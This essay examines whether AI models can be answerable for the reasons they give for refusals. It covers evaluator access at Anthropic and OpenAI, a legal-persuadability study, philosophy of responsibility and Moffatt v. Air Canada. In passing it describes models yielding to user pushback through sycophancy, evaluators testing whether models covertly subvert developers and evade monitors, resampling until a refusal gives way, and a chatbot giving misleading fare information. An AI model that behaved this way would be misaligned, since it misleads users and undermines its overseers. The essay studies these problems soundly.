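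In practice, she appeals by trying again. Suppose the model complies with her request in one run out of ten, as in the earlier example of resampling. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Repeating the request has raised her chance of success from 10 to 41 percent without any new argument. Someone with a harmful request gains just as much from persistence, while an honest user who accepts the first refusal gains nothing. She can also argue with the model, and a good argument may work, but she is then asking the system that refused her to review its own decision.

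A loan applicant usually cannot do even that, because the lender has the account and chooses the prompt. She has to appeal to the lender. If its staff can see only a summary, they may not be able to tell her whether the model misread her payslip.

### What outside evaluators can see

Regulators and auditors can look for faults that no single refusal reveals, if they have enough access. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent evaluators more access than before. These evaluators have access by agreement with the companies and are not regulators.

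Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

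In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about this and describe the important redactions.

Access also let METR disagree publicly with Anthropic. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

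OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organisations. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
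| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their raw reasoning traces, selected tests, safety documents |

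Transluce's agreement explicitly includes access to raw traces for six weeks from early December. METR (2026) also had access to raw reasoning in an earlier evaluation, its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the published post. Apollo Research has to judge whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which would be difficult without reading some of it. EconoTimes's account of the Anthropic arrangement does not mention traces, but evaluators with the same access as the company's risk teams could probably read them.

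Outside evaluators at OpenAI publish under different terms. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

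In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI responded that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

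### Finding faults and answering one person

Unlike outsiders, evaluators with raw traces could count how often a summary omits the consideration that decided an answer, or how often repeated runs refuse the same request under different rules. If they also had the internal policy, they could check whether the model quotes it correctly. But the companies' announcements concern deception, subversion and the speed of AI research, so these evaluators probably won't examine whether refusals give people the right reasons.

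Even an audit that did so would leave most individual cases unexamined. Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions and gives the wrong reason in one percent of them. An auditor who checks 300 decisions at random, and recognises a wrong reason when she sees one, has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

That is enough to show that the lender has a problem, but the sample will include only about three of the 100 applicants who received a wrong reason. To help the rest, the lender has to search for them or give every applicant a way to have their case checked.

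An auditor can learn little about a system from a reason that satisfies one applicant. A family refused housing could receive a complete and correct list of reasons even though the agency's software misreads the assets of every self-employed applicant. The family needs the facts, rules and result in its own case, but the auditor needs to examine many cases, including ones in which nobody complained.

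### People who never used the system

Many people affected by a model's reasoning never see it. A landlord might ask a chatbot which of three applicants to choose and get a page of reasons about their jobs and references. The applicants may never find out he asked, so they cannot correct a mistake about their income. Legal rights to an explanation may cover some decisions of this kind, but people can use those rights only if they know about the decision.

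The same is true of private advice. When the man in the Reddit story asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's tea, the models gave him a verdict and the reasons for it, but his girlfriend had no chance to give her side.

Granting a request can also harm people. If an attacker falsely claims that a real website is for practice and the model helps attack it, the attacker may receive a summary of why the request seemed legitimate, but the website's owner receives no explanation and has no refusal to appeal. Evaluators could find such cases only if they examined granted requests as well as refused ones.

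## Can a language model answer for the reasons it gives?

If a chatbot refuses to help the instructor with her practice website, she can ask why and get a reply within seconds. But people usually want more than that from someone who has made a decision about them. They expect the decider to consider objections and, if the reasons turn out to be bad, to change the decision and repair any damage. Answerability means being open to demands for reasons and having a duty to respond in this way.

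### What makes someone answerable

Much of the recent work on this idea draws on T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In one example, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Smith holds that a person is morally responsible for whatever reflects her evaluative judgments, meaning her views about what counts as a reason for what. Others can sensibly ask her to justify those things, but not her height, since "Why are you so short?" could only be a request for an explanation. By 2008 Scanlon had stopped tying moral criticism to a demand for justification, but Smith kept the connection.

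Someone can be answerable without having a justification to give. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, contrasts a puppy that destroys a couch with a man who fears spiders although he knows they are harmless. You can scold the puppy, but it makes no sense to demand that it justify itself. It does make sense to demand this of the man, even though he has no justification, because his fear ought to depend on the evidence. If Hubbs is right, a language model's ability to produce answers doesn't settle whether it is answerable.

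Smith was replying to David Shoemaker's 2011 paper of the same name, which divides responsibility into three kinds. Attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for other people. Shoemaker imagines a husband, George, who gives his wife carnations every anniversary although she has hinted for years that she wants something else. She is disappointed in his judgment. In another version, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is only answerable in the first case and accountable in the second, while Smith thinks he is responsible in the same way in both cases but has done something worse in the second.

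*Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Shoemaker's scheme allows an agent to be responsible in one sense and not in another. A machine might then be answerable for its judgment even if resenting or punishing it made no sense. Smith's view rules this out, because it holds that anything answerable is also open to blame if it does wrong.

Both philosophers require a judgment to defend, and o1's refusal of the encoded request involved at least two judgments. OpenAI decided that its models should not help with wrongdoing, so any demand to justify that rule should go to OpenAI. But nobody at the company decided that this user's wish to hide from the police showed he was breaking the law. The model wrote that inference during a single run. If anyone has to defend it, it must be either the model or a person who takes responsibility for it afterwards.

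### Producing reasons

Language models can write reasons for almost anything. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the models' outputs are not assertions. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a measuring instrument, but it has not committed itself to anything. A person who says the same words commits herself to the claims that the thing is coloured and that it is not green, and others can hold her to them.

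A language model can state those further claims too, as Sparrow and Flenady admit. They reply that it can't act on them, for instance by stopping when a light turns red. That reply is already weak, because software drives cars and language models change airline bookings. Their better argument, in the same passage, is that nobody can hold the machine responsible if it fails to stop.

### Responding to reasons

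Some philosophers base responsibility on the capacity to respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require a responsible person to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. The person does not have to recognise every good reason.

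Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested how models respond to legal argument. They took 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, half for each side. Twenty judge set-ups (various models, many tested with more and less reasoning) then read the facts and one argument from each side, and chose a winner.

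Each advocate argued for both sides equally often, so a judge that ignored the arguments would have let every advocate win about half the time. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* contests, the judge's persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, for example, the score is 0.25. The average score over all pairs of advocates meant that the more persuasive one won between 58 and about 70 percent of contests, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of its contests against the weakest.

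A good judge should find better arguments more convincing, so these figures are not bad in themselves. Some evidence suggests that legal content mattered. Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments from the real case and set it against the same model without them. The version with the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100, which is hardly better than chance. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently rated it the least persuasive advocate. Without an agreed measure of quality, it is hard to tell whether a judge chose the better argument or the one in a style it is biased towards.

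The effect of argument order is easier to interpret, because order should make no difference. Swapping the two sides changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 percent for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-nano had also seemed the least persuadable judge, probably because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and chose more or less at random.

### Good objections and pressure

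Another of their experiments more closely resembles a user disputing a refusal. Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument for the opposite result, either in a new prompt that didn't mention its earlier verdict or as the user's reply in a conversation that included that verdict. The table shows how often some of the models changed their verdicts.

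| Model | Argument in a new prompt | Argument as a reply to its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 74% | 46% |

The facts and the opposing argument were the same in both versions, so the merits of the case can't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet changed its verdict five times as often when a user seemed to be disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with their users. DeepSeek's model did the opposite and tended to stick to its earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 may have done the same, though it rarely changed its verdict in either version. This isn't obviously better, since someone with a good objection would find such a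 model harder to persuade simply because it had already refused her.

The fact that someone objects can itself be evidence, because she may know something the decider doesn't, but this objector added nothing to the argument. Responding to a good objection means changing the decision because of the objection's content, and making the same change no matter who raises it or how often. A provider could test for this with two versions of the instructor's request. She would add in one message that her site runs on an isolated machine, and in another of the same length she would insist just as firmly without adding any information. A model that responds to reasons should change its answer much more often after the first message.

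Even then, changing the answer might be wrong, because an attacker can also say that his target is an isolated practice site, and the model usually can't check. A person reviewing the refusal could look up the course or write to the college. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may respond differently to pressure.

### Being bound by reasons

Suppose the instructor persuades the model that her site is harmless, and it apologises and helps her. The model may still refuse the next instructor, because the concession changed only that conversation, not its parameters. By contrast, a lender that makes an exception for illness has committed itself to making it again. Sparrow and Flenady point to common-law judges, who follow precedents or justify departing from them, and expect later judges to examine their decisions.

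A company can give a model the power to issue refunds or reopen applications. The model could then correct some mistakes itself, but with the company's money and within the company's limits. If it refused to make amends, a court would have to address its order to the company.

Sparrow and Flenady think the difficulty lies in the nature of the machine itself. They argue that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine it feeling remorse and suffering punishment, and that we recognise such feelings in expressive faces and bodies. This comes close to requiring that it be what Moor called a full ethical agent. They acknowledge that the argument about bodies is controversial, but say their conclusion needs only the premise that machines are not full moral agents.

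A company has no face and feels no remorse of its own, but it can be answerable in practice because it has money, continuing obligations, and officers who can speak for it and change what it does. A language model has none of these. People could provide some of them for a model, for instance by setting aside a fund to compensate those it harms, but they would then have to run the fund and decide when the model's reasons had failed.

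### Defending a trace the model cannot read

If someone returns a week later and asks why the model refused, a new conversation may contain only what she pastes into it. In the notation used earlier, with *q* for the request and *a* for the answer, the model draws its explanation *e* from

P(*e* | *q*, *a*, *w*),

where *w* is her question. The trace doesn't appear in this formula. The explanation may resemble it, because similar parameters produced both, but the model is working out what its reasons might have been.

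Smith says that a person can be answerable for reasons she has forgotten or never consciously considered, as long as she had some and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. A loan officer who has forgotten last year's refusal still has views about lending, and can defend them or give them up. A model's parameters also persist, so its new explanation is some evidence of how it tends to judge such requests. But it is weak evidence about any one refusal, because another run might have complied, and the advocates in the legal study wrote arguments for whichever side the researchers named.

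People also find reasons after the fact. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that most moral judgments begin as quick intuitions, and that people add the reasoning later if someone asks for it. Smith replies that an intuition can itself embody a judgment, which we can expect the person to defend. If the defence fails, the person is under pressure to change their mind, and others will remember what they said. The model's explanation creates no such pressure once the conversation ends.

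The provider may also have replaced the model in the meantime. Ramsoomair argues in *Answering for the past* that people whose values have changed since they did something wrong remain answerable for it if they are still "saliently similar" in some relevant respect. A retrained model might meet that condition for some rules but not others. If OpenAI had withdrawn its rule about wrongdoing, a new model could explain the old refusal only by describing a rule it does not itself follow, while OpenAI could still say whether the rule had been a good one.

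### Machines that reply and people who answer

*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) defends a limited role for machines. Tigard worries that people lose touch with the world when devices act for reasons nobody can discover. He proposes that some devices should recognise demands for answers and respond to them. When a robot dims an elderly woman's lights and she asks why, it might tell her that she sleeps better when the evening settings start at seven. A music app might disclose that a record label had paid for its recommendation.

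Tigard doesn't claim that such devices are moral agents, or that their answers could match human ones. He allows many kinds of answer, including excuses and simple acknowledgements, and notes that an answer can be satisfying without giving the precise reason for an act. That standard is reasonable for dimmed lights but too generous for a refused loan, because the letter about debts might satisfy an applicant whose postcode caused the refusal. Tigard warns that answerable machines could deceive people, and language models have made that danger more pressing because they produce convincing answers so easily.

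Mark Coeckelbergh also starts from the person affected by a decision. He thinks whoever acts must be able to explain the act to that person. Since only humans can give reasons, he argues, humans must answer for what AI systems do. Tigard objects that the affected person must then talk to a proxy instead of directly to the system. The objection has some force for a household robot, because its users will probably never meet its designers. But a loan applicant gains little from talking directly to the model if only the lender can approve the loan.

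Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, in which the makers and operators of a learning machine lack the knowledge or control that blame requires. The gap is narrower for answerability than for blame, although it may seem unfair to make people answer for an inference they could not have predicted. Even if OpenAI's staff did not foresee o1's inference from hiding to lawbreaking, they can read it afterwards, decide whether they accept it, and change the result if they don't. Hatherall (2023), in *Exploring stakeholder perspectives on autonomous systems answerability*, points out that people answer to one another with apologies, restitution and reforms as well as explanations. A company can provide all of these without having been at fault in any deeper sense.

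### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried to avoid answering for its chatbot. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation by its chatbot* reports that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after booking. Staff later said that passengers could not do this, and Moffatt claimed the 880-dollar difference.

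According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But it refused the refund, arguing that the right information was elsewhere on its website and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt. It said Air Canada was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) explains that this description was the tribunal's own reading of the airline's argument. Apparently neither side offered evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which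 Air Canada was responsible. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) adds that the tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot.

Air Canada had already admitted the error and said it would correct the chatbot, but Moffatt had to go to the tribunal for restitution. Nobody suggested that the chatbot could pay it. The tribunal didn't need a theory of machine agency because it could decide the case based on who owned the website.

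The decision has limited reach. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement about a fare rather than a false reason for a decision. Moffatt also had to prove a loss from relying on the statement. A loan applicant might make a similar argument if a lender's letter wrongly gave her debts as the reason for refusing her and she paid a penalty to clear them early. The instructor probably could not, since a chatbot user who is given a wrong reason for a refusal usually loses only time.

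### Adopting a trace

Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output can justify a belief or an action once a suitable person vouches for it and so commits herself to defending it. Replying "the machine said so" to a challenge may help to excuse her, but it doesn't justify the claim. She doesn't need to understand everything inside the machine, and a record of reliable results may be enough. But a record of correct verdicts would not be enough to vouch for the reasons a model gives, since a model can refuse the right requests and cite the wrong rules.

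A company that wanted to adopt a trace as its own reason would have to choose between two claims. If it says "the model refused because of your debts", it is making a claim about cause, which only tests can support, even if the company endorses it. Alternatively, it can say "we refuse because of your debts". For that to be honest, someone with authority must check the figures and the lending rule, decide the application for that reason, and be ready to approve the loan if the reason does not hold. The stated reason then becomes the real basis of the lender's decision, whatever first led the model to recommend refusal.

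This would correct the letter to the applicant whose debts are 52 percent of her income, but it might not fix the system. Suppose 100 applicants exceed the debt limit, half of them in a favoured postcode and half in another. The model refuses all 50 in the other postcode but only 20 in the favoured one. Staff review the 70 refusals and correctly confirm them all, because each applicant's debts exceed the limit. The other 30 applicants receive loans, and nobody reviews their applications because nobody complains about an approval. The lender has a sound reason for each refusal but still treats people differently because of where they live. If it gives the debt limit as its reason for refusing people, it must apply the limit to approvals too.

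The company should usually adopt a short statement drawn from the trace and keep the trace as evidence. A trace contains guesses and abandoned ideas that no company should have to defend. If providers had to stand behind every line, they would also have a strong incentive to train models to write presentable traces. OpenAI was trying to avoid such training when it hid o1's traces.

Nobody can review every chatbot refusal this way. A provider could vouch for the kinds of reasons its model gives, based on published tests, and promise that a person will read the trace when a user disputes a refusal. That person would either confirm the reason on the company's behalf or withdraw it and reverse the refusal. A business that has built a product on the model may receive only an encrypted trace, so it would need the provider's help to do the same. If the provider won't supply the reason, the business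 should decide the case again on grounds it can state and defend.
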